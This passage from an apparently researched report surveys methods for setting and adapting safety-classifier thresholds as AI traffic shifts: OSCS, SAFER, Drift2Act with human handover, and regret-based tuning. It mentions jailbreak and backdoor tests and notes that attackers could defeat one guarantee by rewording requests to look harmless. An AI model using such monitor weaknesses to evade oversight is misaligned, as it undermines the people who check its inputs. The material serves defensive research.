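They list two main limitations. The monitor inherits any weakness that attackers can exploit in the scoring model, and it ignores how scores may normally vary from one step to the next. The test data also resembled the calibration data, and the sequential tests in this comparison respond to evidence within one conversation but don't adjust to new kinds of traffic. The results are therefore a good reason to prefer a simple threshold when traffic is stable, but they don't show how well it would work after the traffic changes.

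### Adjusting decisions without examples of attacks

*OSCS*, presented by Hu, Zhang and colleagues at ICML 2026, adapts to changing traffic without any labelled attacks. As inputs arrive, the method updates an estimate of how the scores are distributed. It uses that estimate to calculate how likely each input is to be harmless, then accepts or rejects the input immediately.

The same researchers explain the calculation in a related method for judging a whole batch of inputs at once, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *SAFER*. For an input with score *w*, the probability that it is harmless is

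$$L(w) = \frac{\pi\,\rho_{\text{clean}}(w)}{\rho_{\text{all}}(w)},$$

where π is the share of inputs that are harmless, and the two densities describe how common the score is among harmless inputs and among all inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs are harmless, and a narrow range of scores contains 2% of the harmless inputs and 3% of all inputs. An input in that range is harmless with probability 0.9 × 0.02/0.03, or 60%. SAFER accepts the inputs most likely to be harmless first, and continues for as long as the estimated share of malicious inputs among those accepted stays within the operator's limit.

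This lets the cutoff respond to an attack without needing labels. If attacks surge, scores typical of attacks become more common in the traffic as a whole but not among harmless inputs, so *L* falls for those scores and the system rejects more of them. SAFER will also treat harmless requests as suspicious if users start sending ones with scores that were rare in the clean sample.

*OSCS* guarantees that the false acceptance rate stays within the limit, apart from an excess that shrinks towards zero under mild conditions. SAFER has a similar guarantee, which assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed mixture of clean and malicious ones, and that their scores have smooth, bounded densities. It also assumes that no attack looks more harmless than a set share of the clean sample, which was 90% in the experiments. Attackers could break this assumption by rewording their requests until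 they look ordinary. Even with the smoothest densities the theorem covers, halving the excess takes more than 16 times as much data.

Hu and colleagues describe SAFER's false acceptance rate as the share of backdoored inputs that get through, which would be a miss rate, but their formula measures the share of accepted inputs that are malicious. Khosravi and Huo use the same kind of measure as that formula in Conformal Selective Acting. It is a poor guide to safety when harmful requests are rare.

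OSCS kept false acceptances under control in tests on jailbreaks and on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. The project's published code runs the backdoor tests on streams of 20,000 inputs from datasets of news stories, Yelp reviews and toxic content. These streams are much smaller and more uniform than the traffic of a general-purpose chatbot.

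### Handing over to people when safety is uncertain

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) introduces Drift2Act, a method that uses a risk certificate to decide how to respond to a shift. It repeatedly labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate across all recent cases. If the bound is within the limit, the system keeps running and can make simple corrections, such as recalibrating. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

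The certificate doesn't depend on how the traffic changes. It requires each case's loss to be between 0 and 1, and the labelled cases to be a uniform random sample of the recent window, or of predefined groups within it. In the experiments, the bound then has a 95% probability of never falling below the true error rate for the window. Like other certificates based on past traffic, it can lag behind an abrupt shift.

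Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on image classification with a 20% error limit and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the results on tissue scans from a series of hospitals.

| Method | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
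| Drift2Act without the certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the controller with and without the certificate, because nothing else differs. The certificate removed all seven violations and raised the cost by about a third. It also reduced violations from 11 to one on pictures in several artistic styles, and from eight to none on artificially altered photographs. Some of this improvement may come from handing over more cases, but the main results don't report handovers separately.

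A 20% limit on all errors is much easier to certify than a low miss rate on rare requests. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 labels are enough to certify an error rate below 20% on a single date with 95% confidence, if the sample contains no errors. By the earlier calculation, certifying a miss rate below 1% takes about 680 harmful requests, even with a universal portfolio. In the running example, collecting that many would take nearly a week with every request labelled. A refusal system that followed Drift2Act's rule would have to send requests to people, or refuse them, until it had that evidence.

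### Regret-based tuning and providers' practice

Neither Leong's system nor Drift2Act minimises regret, and Leong leaves Gibbs and Candès' adaptive rule for future work. In their WildGuardMix experiment, Skalse and colleagues did test an algorithm that has a regret bound, but they used stored safety prompts rather than live traffic.

A limited search of preprints found no test of a regret-minimising threshold on live AI traffic, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. One candidate is AEGIS, a moderation system that *C-SafeGen* (2026) cites, which adapts an ensemble of language models online. Algorithms like Hedge are well suited to weighting several classifiers. Success at this would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the same approach works for moving one classifier's threshold.

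These studies also don't examine how AI providers set and revise thresholds in practice. In the two cases described earlier, Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 and Meta's lower thresholds in 2023, the companies chose the changes instead of leaving them to a tuning algorithm.
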